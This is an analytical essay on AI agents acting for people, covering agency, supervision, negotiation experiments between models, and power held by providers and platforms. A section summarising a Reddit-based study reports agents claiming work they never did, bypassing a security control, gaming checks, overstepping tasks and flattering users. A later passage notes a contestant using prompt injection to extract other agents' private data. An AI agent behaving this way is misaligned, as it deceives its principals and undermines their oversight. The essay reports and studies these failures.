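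The opposing claim is that agency consists in choosing, so a person who hands over the choosing has less agency, even if she gets more of what she wants. People rarely know just what they want before they start looking. They find out by comparing options, by being told "no", and by noticing what they mind giving up. A man whose AI agents pick his flat, his holidays and his reading may like all of it, but he lives rather like a child whose parents choose well for him. This happens through many separate delegations, so he could easily miss it.

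Both claims could be true of the same person, since one is mainly about the results she gets and the other about how she gets them. To judge between them, we need to know which parts of agency she gives up.

### Habit, imagined futures and present judgement

In *What Is Agency?* (1998), the sociologists Emirbayer and Mische divided agency into three elements: drawing on past habits, imagining alternative futures, and judging how to fit both to present circumstances. All three appear in the desk sale.

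| Element | What the seller supplied | What her AI agent supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Very little, unless she mentioned how she usually sells things | Ways of describing and haggling that its model acquired in training |
| Imagined futures | The desk gone within a week, and at least $40 for it | Small plans, such as what price to ask first |
| Present judgement | The limit of $40, which she set before any buyer appeared | Every response to the buyer's offers, including the acceptance of $52 |

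The AI agent makes almost all the judgements during the sale, while the seller still imagines the main outcome she wants. Her habits mostly no longer affect the sale. Perhaps she always takes $10 off for students, or refuses to sell to anyone rude. People seldom notice their own habits, so a two-sentence brief will probably omit them.

The elements also affect one another. The buyer pictured a desk in a small room, but if he had looked through the listings himself, he might have seen a folding table and changed his mind. His AI agent had no reason to show him one. Delegating the judgement can therefore leave a person with a goal they would otherwise have revised.

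In the seminar notes *Reading Interrogations #11. Structure & Agency*, Desmond stresses that Emirbayer and Mische meant the three elements as analytical distinctions, and that any concrete action contains all of them to some degree. Briefing an AI agent is also an action, so the seller did use her judgement when she settled on $40, but she used it once, early, and with less information than she would have had during the bargaining.

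A similar split has been measured in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with the company's coding agent. An AI classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This roughly matches the desk sale, although 30% is a large share of the planning to leave to an agent.

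The same data support the claim that AI agents extend what people can do. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached a verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29% of the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lawyer who may never have learned to program builds a script that flags missing clauses across a folder of contracts. Knowing the subject at hand mattered more than a background in software. Sessions by novices in the subject succeeded 15% of the time, against 28–33% for everyone from intermediate level up. These figures come from an AI model's reading of transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

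### Ten books and a five-minute chat

If a person lets an AI agent judge for her, it matters how closely its judgement matches her own. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this in a more controlled sequel to the company's first office market. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent five minutes telling Claude about their taste in reading. Their AI agents then bargained with one another over the books, in the hope that each person would get a good one to read over the summer.

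Each employee also ranked ten books by preference, so that Anthropic could compare the ranking with the AI agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the AI agent matched the employee on about 27, only about five more than the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

Another way to read the figure is to suppose that the AI agent knows the person's preference for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses the rest. Then 0.61 = *k* + 0.5(1 − *k*), so *k* = 0.22. The AI agent did as well as if it had known the answer for about one pair in five. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and that seems fair, since a colleague might do no better after five minutes. People also don't agree perfectly with themselves from one week to the next. But it is a weak basis for letting an AI agent choose something that matters. (For a book swap it hardly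 matters if the AI agent muddles two books that the person would never have picked.)

The AI agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. In Emirbayer and Mische's terms, the agents' present judgement was competent but was based on too little information about each person's habits and hopes.

A longer interview would help with things people know but forgot to say, such as that they already own a snowboard. It would help less with things they don't know yet. A reader who tells Claude that she likes crime novels might pick up a history of salt in a shop and want it. No interview could have revealed that preference, because she didn't have it until she saw the book. Losing such discoveries is the best argument that delegation shrinks agency, and better trading would not answer it. An AI agent could partly answer it by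 bringing back a few surprising options, but then the person has to spend time choosing again.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the outcomes of the negotiations more than the instructions did. If this also holds for instructions that principals write themselves, someone who words her brief carefully will gain less than she hopes, because her main way of steering the agent has less effect than the choice of model. But this finding is about success in negotiation, and instructions may still matter a great deal for whether an AI agent goes after the right book.

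### The work of supervision

A person can keep more of her present judgement by watching the AI agent and stepping in. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how often this becomes necessary and the burden it places on users. They looked at cases where an agent did the work differently from how its user expected, even if it finished the job. They gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. After reading a first batch themselves, they used a language model to search for further kinds of failure and label the remaining posts. They identified 6,623 reported failures of 23 kinds, which they sorted into seven groups.

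| Group | What the AI agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Runs on without progress, wastes money or stops too soon | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports work it never did, or misstates its tools or sources | 17.3% |
| Limits of autonomy | Goes beyond the task, or takes a serious step without asking | 15.7% |
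| Social norms | Sounds too certain, flatters, or gives way too easily | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Discloses private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes the check but misses the point | 1.9% |

These are shares of complaints, mostly from programmers, so they don't show how often AI agents fail. Adherence failures fell from about 31% of the complaints to 21% over the period, while complaints about AI agents that run on or waste resources became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that people responded by giving them longer tasks.

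In July and August 2026 they also asked 73 experienced users to rate five short scenarios each. Users tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. One of the most serious was an AI agent bypassing a security control to complete its task. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so the exact order is unreliable, but the general pattern suggests that people supervising agents are more likely to notice flattery than a disabled safeguard.

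People can't rely much on memory either. Only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure when asked at the start for an example of their own. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated the scenario about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted.

Supervising an AI agent can take more time than the agent saves. One Reddit user complained that babysitting an AI agent took several times longer than doing the work alone. A participant in the survey discarded everything the AI agent had changed, made the fix by hand, and from then on checked every change instead of trusting the summary. In cases like these, the AI agent has replaced one job with another, probably duller one, without enlarging anyone's agency. Yet the survey participant rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

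Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users how the AI agent has understood the task before it starts, grouping its actions by goal while it works, and providing screenshots or replays afterwards. These seem sensible, especially the last, since users otherwise depend on the AI agent's own report, and false reports are a common complaint. But someone still has to review the screenshots or replays. Anthropic's employees can't read everything their AI agents write, so they would need replays short enough to fit the little time they have for checking.

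### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often feel that it has enlarged their agency. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The participants kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews at home or at work. They most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. One woman in Singapore, called Charmaine in the study, credited AI with better emails, faster promotion and more respect from male colleagues.

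Mistakes did little to put these users off. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that perceived gains in agency explain continued use better than trust in the machine does.

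That is good evidence about why people keep using chatbots, but much weaker evidence that their agency has grown. All the main participants were daily users, and anyone who had felt diminished by AI had probably given it up. Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that some gains may be illusory or short-lived. The largest perceived gains were among people with unstable lives and little support. Perhaps help is worth most to them, or perhaps they had the most reason to hope. And few participants felt any more able to influence the job market, the government or AI itself. (Google funded the study, though most participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product.)

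Self-reports from people who use AI agents at work have the same weakness. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them 50% more productive, but people who dismiss the work they had to redo may well overestimate such gains. Dismissing it can be reasonable if the agent saves far more time on other days. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to time the work with and without the agent, including the time spent checking its output.

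The feeling may also depend on the kind of help. Beacock and colleagues did their fieldwork before AI agents were widespread. Their participants mostly took advice or drafts and then acted themselves, as Charmaine did when she sent the emails and sat in the meetings. The seller did almost nothing and got $52 for her desk, so she may have gained as much as Charmaine in practice but felt it less.

### Does judgement weaken with disuse?

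Many of the same users worried about what AI was doing to them. Travis, an American who used it for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Others feared they would become too dependent on AI to improve.

Delegation could plausibly weaken a person's judgement, because people improve their judgement by making a choice, seeing how it turns out and adjusting. An AI agent that haggles for the seller makes the choices for her and hides most of the results. She never learns whether a firm refusal at $48 would have brought the buyer up to $60. After twenty such sales she knows twenty prices, but she has little idea of what she could have got by holding out. This can also leave her with less sense of what limit is reasonable for the next sale, a decision she still makes herself. It could also make her worse at supervising the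 agent, if knowing the subject helps people direct an AI agent as much as the coding data suggest.

But people stop practising many things without becoming worse at running their lives. Few adults can still do long division quickly, and losing that skill doesn't seem to have harmed their judgement about money. Someone who delegates may also practise other things, such as explaining what she wants and comparing results. So the loss of practice matters mainly when making the choices she now delegates was how she learned to make the ones she keeps.

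The best direct evidence comes from medicine and schools. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI in an exam where nobody had it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

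Both studies concern advice in the sense used here, because the doctors still held the instrument and decided what to remove, and the students still wrote down the answers. Beacock and colleagues' participants were also mostly taking advice, and their fears are not measured effects. The study by Mittal and colleagues is about delegation, but it didn't test anyone's judgement. In that study, people who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, which hints in the other direction. Delegation may have taught them what to look for, or the group may include only people who noticed, since nobody can report a failure they missed.

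Relying on AI therefore probably weakens some skills, but how far this applies to delegation is mostly a guess. Delegation could weaken them more, because the person doesn't even make the final decision, or less, because someone who never looks at the AI agent's reasoning is less likely to get used to deferring to it in tasks she still does herself. Researchers could settle much of this by having one group sell things through AI agents for six months while another group sells without them, then asking everyone to haggle unaided and to write a brief for an agent.

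### Handing over by degrees

A person doesn't have to choose between doing everything and delegating everything. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose four levels for handing decisions to a long-lasting personal AI agent, which they call an avatar. For the desk, the levels might work like this:

- At level 0, the AI agent drafts the listing, and the seller does the rest.
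- At level 1, it writes to buyers, but she decides on each counteroffer.
- At level 2, it haggles by itself and checks with her at a few set points, such as before it accepts a price.
- At level 3, it completes the sale, and she reviews it afterwards and changes the rules for next time if she wants to.

The same AI agent can work at different levels for different matters, and at every level the person can change her goals or take the decisions back. Wu and colleagues think current products such as Muse are moving from level 1 to level 2. In one of their examples, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The AI agent should first look for a later departure, and bring the conflict to the user only if neither the trip nor the meeting can be moved.

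They also propose a score that lowers an AI agent's rating according to how much supervision it needs. The score is *U* − *λP*, where *U* is the value of the result after running costs, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *P* is the human effort required, as a multiple of the effort the task takes without AI. The weight *λ* sets how heavily effort counts. If *U* is 0.6 and *λ* is 0.5, an AI agent that needs a fifth of the usual effort scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while one that produces the same result with three times the usual effort scores 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. Nobody has yet shown that the score predicts anything, but it would at least stop a company from advertising the finished work without counting the supervision it took.

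The score is seriously flawed as a measure of agency, though, because it counts a person's involvement against the AI agent. If agency consists in choosing, she should want to keep some of that involvement. An hour in a bookshop would count against the agent just as an hour spent correcting its mistakes would. Wu and colleagues could reply that the value of a result may include the user's satisfaction, so someone who enjoys choosing would place less value on having it done for her. But that reply doesn't address the case of a man who is perfectly satisfied with a life his AI agents picked, even though he did little of the choosing.

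The right to take decisions back is a better safeguard, but it requires that a person notice when something is wrong and still be able to do the task. If the worst failures really are the hardest to see, people will often miss them. For now, more checkpoints would probably help. In the Reddit posts, users complained about an AI agent taking a serious step without asking more than three times as often as they complained about one asking needlessly. But checkpoints can also lead to worse choices. In the bargaining game with coloured chips, players who kept the final decision often turned down proposals that were better than their own.

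For the desk, level 3 probably enlarges the seller's agency. She wanted the desk gone, didn't want to haggle, and sells furniture so rarely that she has little skill to lose. Level 1 or 2 seems wiser for someone choosing where to live, because she will learn what she wants partly by looking at homes. Savings are a harder case, because many people would gladly never think about them, but mistakes can stay hidden for years. Aviation regulators encourage airline pilots to fly by hand occasionally so that they can take over when the autopilot can't handle a situation. Similarly, a person whose AI agent manages her money might make a few decisions herself each year.

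## Who gains when AI agents bargain with one another?

At $52, the buyer of the desk gained $18 and the seller gained $12. If they had haggled in person, we would probably attribute the difference to his skill, her impatience, or how badly each of them wanted the deal. When AI agents haggle for them, the difference may also come from the agents' models and instructions. Researchers have run more than 200,000 simulated negotiations to find out how much these things matter. The results show fairly well who gains, but whether the winner has power over the loser depends on what we mean by power.

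### Weber and Lukes on power

Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. It can rest on money, charm or a better AI agent, so the buyer could have power over the seller without any talent for bargaining. The part about resistance is harder to apply, because only the seller's AI agent resisted, and the seller herself didn't know there was anything to resist.

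The British sociologist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power has three dimensions, and that most researchers had looked only at the first. In the first, people disagree openly and one side wins. In the second, one side controls which disagreements come up. In the third, one side shapes what other people want or notice, so they never object.

Lukes takes one example from Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against dirty air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, and people expected it to object, so for years the subject hardly came up. Someone who studied only the votes the company won or lost would have missed its influence.

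According to Lukes, one party exercises power over another by affecting it in a way contrary to its interests, even if the affected party does not complain or know about it. His account is useful for studying bargaining between AI agents because people may not be able to tell how well their agents bargained.

### One office, four markets

Anthropic used its staff market to test what happens when some people have better AI agents than others. It ran four parallel copies of the market with the same employees, goods and instructions. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees filled in a survey before learning how the copies differed and which one was real. The real market used only Opus, so the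 losses described here from having the weaker model were hypothetical.

A nicer bicycle will sell for more with any model. Because the same people and goods appeared in every copy, Anthropic could compare how each person or item did with Opus and with Haiku. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

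| Outcome | Difference with the stronger model | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so two or three dollars was a sizeable part of a typical price. Some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, let several buyers bid the price up, and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

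The extra deals may matter more than the prices. The four markets produced 782 deals, so the average employee took part in between five and six per market, and two more is a large increase. But some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of colleagues, if Opus agents reached the same buyers before Haiku agents did. In that case, the market as a whole gained less than the people with Opus did.

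The two price effects nearly cancel out. If a seller switches from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68, and if the buyer then does the same, it falls by $2.45, ending 23 cents above where it started. A better model therefore improves someone's prices mainly while the people she deals with have a worse one. Once everyone has upgraded, they may all be paying for a better model and getting much the same prices as before.

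Employees rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where the two ends meant that one side or the other had been treated unfairly and 4 was neutral. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this quite well. The rankings are weaker evidence, because with a sample of 28, the true share of people who prefer the Opus result could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

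Telling an AI agent to be tough made little difference. One employee wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his AI agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later book swap at Anthropic gave similar results.

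The experiment was limited to colleagues bargaining over small sums, who had little reason to exploit one another. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate how well Opus agents haggled if those agents were better at finding promising counterparts. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the dollar amounts may not carry over to them. But companies still sell cheaper and more expensive models side by side, so unequal representation could well persist.

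### Better models, better prices

Other experiments also mostly show that the model matters. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports on a 2025 study that used 100 real products, including cars, electronics and property. Buyers with a weaker AI agent paid around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally strong, and sellers with a weaker one lost up to 14% of their profit. A small change in price can be a large change in profit. If a shop buys a phone for $850 and sells it for $1,000, a 2% discount costs it $20, or 13% of its $150 profit. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* notes that larger, more advanced models were consistently better buyers in the study.

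In December 2026, Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) had already described a tournament with the same numbers of models and negotiations. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 products. The seller named a price first, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. All the models got the same instruction template, which included expert advice on haggling.

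Bergemann and colleagues measured what share of the surplus each side won. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, averaging 47% as buyer and 77% as seller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst buyer, with 24%, and DeepSeek-V3 was the worst seller, with 50%. Sellers generally did better, probably because they named the first price.

For the desk, the price is the seller's $40 limit plus the seller's share of the $30 surplus.

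| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's share | Price of the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 38.2% | $51.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | $55.45 |
| o3 | o3 | 67.7% | $60.31 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | $66.52 |

The actual price of $52 is close to the one in the first row, which was the best result for a buyer in the tournament. If the seller had used o3 instead of DeepSeek-V3 while the buyer kept o3, the price would have risen by almost $9, without the two people speaking to each other or changing their limits. The seller's gain would have risen from about $11 to $20, and the buyer's would have fallen from about $19 to $10.

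The best seller, o3, opened high and then made concessions. On average, it first asked for three times its limit, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. For the desk, that would mean an opening price of around $122. Even so, o3 closed more deals than any other model, both as a seller and as a buyer. As a buyer, it also got some weaker models to sell below their own limits. Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but still closed the fewest deals.

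In the tournament, however, buyers couldn't go elsewhere. The buyer's AI agent in the desk sale was comparing several desks, so it might have skipped one listed at $122. The tournament therefore probably exaggerates how well a very high opening price would work in a market with many sellers.

The five models are old, but newer ones differ too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max against one another in negotiations between companies in a supply chain. Against the other two, Gemini won 67% of the surplus as buyer, while Qwen kept 27% as seller. GPT-5.2 won 55% as buyer against the other models but only 38% against a copy of itself. A model's advantage therefore depends on its opponent, much as power depends on a relationship in Weber's definition. Advertising an AI agent as winning 55% of the surplus would be misleading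 without naming its opponents.

*LLM Rationalis?*, however, compared people with four language models and found that better models weren't better negotiators. The models tended to open with extreme offers and aim for fixed points, whether or not they had the stronger position, while people adapted. So a model that scores higher on other tests may not always haggle better. But studies by Anthropic and by Bergemann and colleagues measured the gains directly, and both found clear gaps between models.

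### Instructions and tone

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, MIT researchers Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had people compete through the instructions they wrote for AI agents. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents met in 180,098 negotiations. Some negotiations concerned only a price, such as that of a chair. Others, such as a rental contract, had several terms, so both sides could gain if each gave way on what it cared about less. An AI model scored every set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

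Warm AI agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, they actually earned fewer points. Dominant AI agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer. Suppose a warm AI agent closes 95% of its deals and gains $14 on each, while a dominant one closes 80% and gains $16. The warm one averages $13.30 per negotiation and the dominant one $12.80. (These figures are only an illustration, and with slightly different ones the dominant AI agent would win.)

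This need not conflict with the success of o3, because an AI agent can thank the other side, ask what it needs and still hardly move on price. Vaccaro and colleagues treat warmth and dominance as separate dimensions and found no significant interaction between them. Flash's mistake as a buyer was to give way too fast, which a friendly tone doesn't require. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth alone was not enough and AI agents also had to stand up for their own interests.

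The MIT results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that instructions hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is that the instructions were very different. Entrants at MIT were competing for prizes and could test and rewrite detailed instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferences in a short chat. Two successful entrants at MIT used techniques that few ordinary sellers would think of. The overall winner had its AI agent work through goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before each offer. The other entrant hid commands in messages to make opposing AI agents reveal private information, a technique called prompt injection.

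Anthropic also acknowledges contrary evidence from Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions and demographic characteristics affected how well their AI agents did. The warmth results are only correlations, and people who write friendly instructions may also write clearer ones. The model affects outcomes even for people who put no effort into their instructions, but skilled and persistent people can gain something extra from theirs.

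### Unequal AI agents

If better AI agents get better deals, it matters who has them. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, name three ways in which people can be unequal:

- Availability is whether someone can use an AI agent at all. A seller without one has to answer the buyer's AI agent herself, at whatever hour it writes.
- Quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other software, and disposition. An aggressive disposition can help in haggling and hurt in customer service.
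- Quantity is how many AI agents someone can run. A furniture dealer with 200 of them could bargain with every desk seller in a city on the same afternoon.

Most of the experiments above are about the quality of AI agents. The number of agents could matter just as much, because a dealer who is bargaining over 200 desks can walk away from any seller who holds out. He might do well even if his agents are mediocre. The seller can also talk to several buyers at once, but she has only one desk to sell.

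Sharp and colleagues expect the three kinds of inequality to compound, since people who can afford many AI agents can usually afford good ones. They also think AI agents, unlike earlier technology, compete directly with one another. A faster laptop helps its owner write letters but usually doesn't make a neighbour's letters worse. In a negotiation over price alone, whatever a better AI agent gains for one side, the other side loses. Almost half of the employees in Anthropic's market said they would pay for an AI agent like theirs. If providers charge more for better agents, people with more money will tend to get better prices.

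### The case for AI agents as equalisers

Some people already haggle much better than others, and many hate doing it. Sharp and colleagues also describe how AI agents could reduce inequality, for example by comparing prices, spotting deceptive offers and filling in forms for people who now miss out on benefits. Basic agents may also become good enough for most purposes as running costs fall and extra intelligence makes less difference.

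In a simple model, the price departs from an even split in proportion to the difference in bargaining ability between the two sides. If people haggle for themselves, the difference is between their own abilities. If both use the same AI agent, there is no difference, however badly either would have done alone. If they use different agents, the difference is between the agents' abilities. AI agents therefore reduce inequality if the agents people use differ less in ability than the people themselves do.

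There is some evidence that AI agents can provide negotiating skill that used to be scarce. *PieArena* (2026), which draws on 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school, found that several AI agents matched or beat the students. Someone who has never haggled could get help comparable to a trained negotiator's. But a Google DeepMind study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), compared 216 people with leading language models in a trading game and found that the models won only about the same total surplus as the people. Even average ability, though, would be a big improvement for people who now accept the first offer.

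Small models can also learn to bargain. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained models as sellers using reinforcement learning, which rewards better results. Google's Gemma 4 model with 4.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, improved its score from 0.43 to 0.52. This matched Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model without this training, but Gemma did slightly worse than Sonnet in an unfamiliar kind of negotiation. A version with 12 billion parameters scored 0.60 and outperformed Sonnet in the unfamiliar kind too.

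That is good evidence that strong bargaining needn't stay expensive, but some people may still bargain better than others. After the same training, the version with 31 billion parameters scored 0.62, slightly higher than the one with 12 billion, so size still helped. Large firms can train models too, and they have far more past negotiations to learn from. Training can also go wrong. When Bergemann and colleagues taught a small model by example, it won a larger share of the surplus but, as a seller, closed fewer than half of the deals it could have made. Further training restored the deals but lost most of the gains.

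Equally capable AI agents can't make up for unequal circumstances either. Suppose the seller has to empty her garage by tonight and would now take $10. The surplus grows to $60, and an even split gives a price of $40, down from $55. Her urgency costs her $15, more than she would gain by replacing DeepSeek-V3 with o3 in the earlier example. A tenant with nowhere else to live has the same problem on a larger scale. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less in such cases, because people with very poor alternatives will keep negotiating even if the other side treats them badly.

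Practical Ecommerce points out that most online purchases have a fixed price, so an AI agent that bargains better might not benefit a shop. But many of the largest deals in people's lives are negotiable, including wages, rent and house prices. Haggling might also spread, because shops use fixed prices partly to save time, which is less scarce for AI agents.

Cheap AI agents will probably help people who bargain badly, especially against other individuals. The benefit looks smaller against a large firm that can use better agents, run more of them and wait longer for a deal. Researchers could test this by having people of varying skill bargain on their own, then through the same AI agent, and then through whichever agent they would normally pay for. If the gap between people's results narrowed when they shared an agent but widened again when they used their own, the main obstacle to equality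 would be the price of good agents.

### Losses that people don't notice

Suppose the seller gets $51 for her desk and never finds out that a better model would have got her $60. Lukes's first dimension of power describes the haggling well enough, since one AI agent pushed the price up and the other pushed it down. But researchers who study this dimension look for disagreements that the parties know about, and the seller has none with the buyer because she is pleased with her $51.

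The second dimension of power involves keeping complaints from being heard. A platform would have this power if it let AI agents bargain over the price but not over who pays for delivery, and sellers resented the restriction. The desk seller's case doesn't fit because the seller has no complaint to suppress.

Only Lukes's third dimension of power covers someone who loses and is content. Critics have often objected that Lukes has to say what is in people's interests when they see nothing wrong. That is less of a problem here, because we could ask the seller whether she would rather have had $60. But the third dimension also requires someone to shape what she wants or notices. The buyer didn't do this, and he doesn't know about the missing $9 either.

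The first dimension therefore explains how she lost the money, and the third explains why she doesn't object, but only if somebody helps keep her from finding out. In the staff market, that was Anthropic, which decided who got which model and, for good experimental reasons, told nobody until the end. Employees with Opus were as unaware of their advantage as those with Haiku were of their disadvantage. By Weber's definition, the employees with Opus had power because they were more likely to get their way. On Lukes's account, Anthropic is a better candidate for the one who held power.

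People may also notice a loss and not mind it. Before they answered the survey, Anthropic's employees saw their results from all four markets, which is far more than an ordinary user would see. Some may have preferred a book they wanted at $9 to one they didn't want at $6. To test this, researchers could show people what the same item sold for with the other model, explain why, and ask them again whether the deal was fair. If the ratings changed, people had missed a loss they cared about. If the ratings stayed near 4, many probably think a couple of dollars is a reasonable price for not having to haggle.

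## What power do providers and platforms gain?

Anthropic decided which model represented each employee in its staff market, and other providers have similar power over their customers. Platforms have a different kind of power because they decide which AI agents may enter and what those agents can do there. Older theories about lawyers, managers and union leaders explain much of this power, but an AI provider could serve 50 million clients, far more than any lawyer has had.

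### Why principals can't police a representative

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when a representative acts for someone else, the principal. The representative has different goals and knows more about the job, so it can serve itself without the principal finding out. The principal can watch the representative, pay for results or accept some loss, but each option has a cost.

The sociologist Susan Shapiro reviewed this work in *Agency Theory* (2005) and thought that economists tended to overstate the principal's control. People often hire a representative because they lack the skill to do the job, so they can't judge it well either. A patient, for example, can't easily tell whether her surgeon did well. Shapiro also stressed that representatives often serve several principals whose interests conflict.

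It can be hard for people to tell whether an AI agent is acting in their interest, and a provider's size makes this problem worse. Suppose 50 million people each let the same provider's AI agent spend $20 a week, and the agent steers them to products that cost 1% more than necessary. Each person loses 20 cents a week, or about $10 a year, which is too little to be worth investigating, but together they lose $520 million a year. A customer who did investigate would see only her own purchases, while the provider could see the pattern across all its customers.

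But a provider's size also makes it easier to check in one respect. A researcher who tests one copy of an AI agent learns something about all the others, provided it behaves the same way outside the test, whereas human brokers each have their own habits. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, an early attempt at such testing, covers 40 scenarios about consumers and seven about businesses. It judges AI agents against the standard of fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a trustee or lawyer to put the client first. That is far too few scenarios to detect a 1% tilt in prices, but a regulator could run thousands.

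Sometimes one provider's agents represent both sides, as in Anthropic's market, where Claude always bargained with Claude. If this happened with the desk, one company's computers would hold both people's limits. Human brokers who act for both sides generally have to tell both sides and get their consent.

How a provider earns money affects what it would be tempted to do with both limits. If it takes 5% of the price, it earns more when the buyer pays more. If it charges a flat fee for each completed sale, it doesn't care about the price but wants both AI agents to give way quickly. A monthly subscription seems safest for both people, since the provider then mostly needs them to keep subscribing.

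### Bourdieu on spokespersons

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was more pessimistic about representation. In *Delegation and Political Fetishism* (1984), he argued that isolated people with little power can make themselves heard only by authorising someone to speak for them. A union, for example, gains power because its leader speaks in its name. Its members then forget that his power came from them and see it as his own. He can tell them what "the workers" want, and any worker who disagrees appears to oppose the group. Bourdieu thought that delegation carried this risk from the start, and that the risk was greatest for people with no other way to be heard.

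Bourdieu's argument fits a provider's dealings with other companies better than its dealings with its users, who don't form a movement and can cancel whenever they like. Meta can bring a shop millions of customers through Muse or send them elsewhere. It has that bargaining power only because each user delegated some shopping to it, yet the users take no part in the negotiations. So even a provider that serves every user honestly, and raises none of Shapiro's concerns, can use their combined business for its own ends.

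### Defaults, paid placement and data

A short mandate leaves gaps, and the provider's default settings fill many of them. The buyer of the desk didn't say whether to search two sites or twenty, or whether faster delivery was worth another $5. Few people will look at such settings, so a provider can redirect a lot of trade by changing one.

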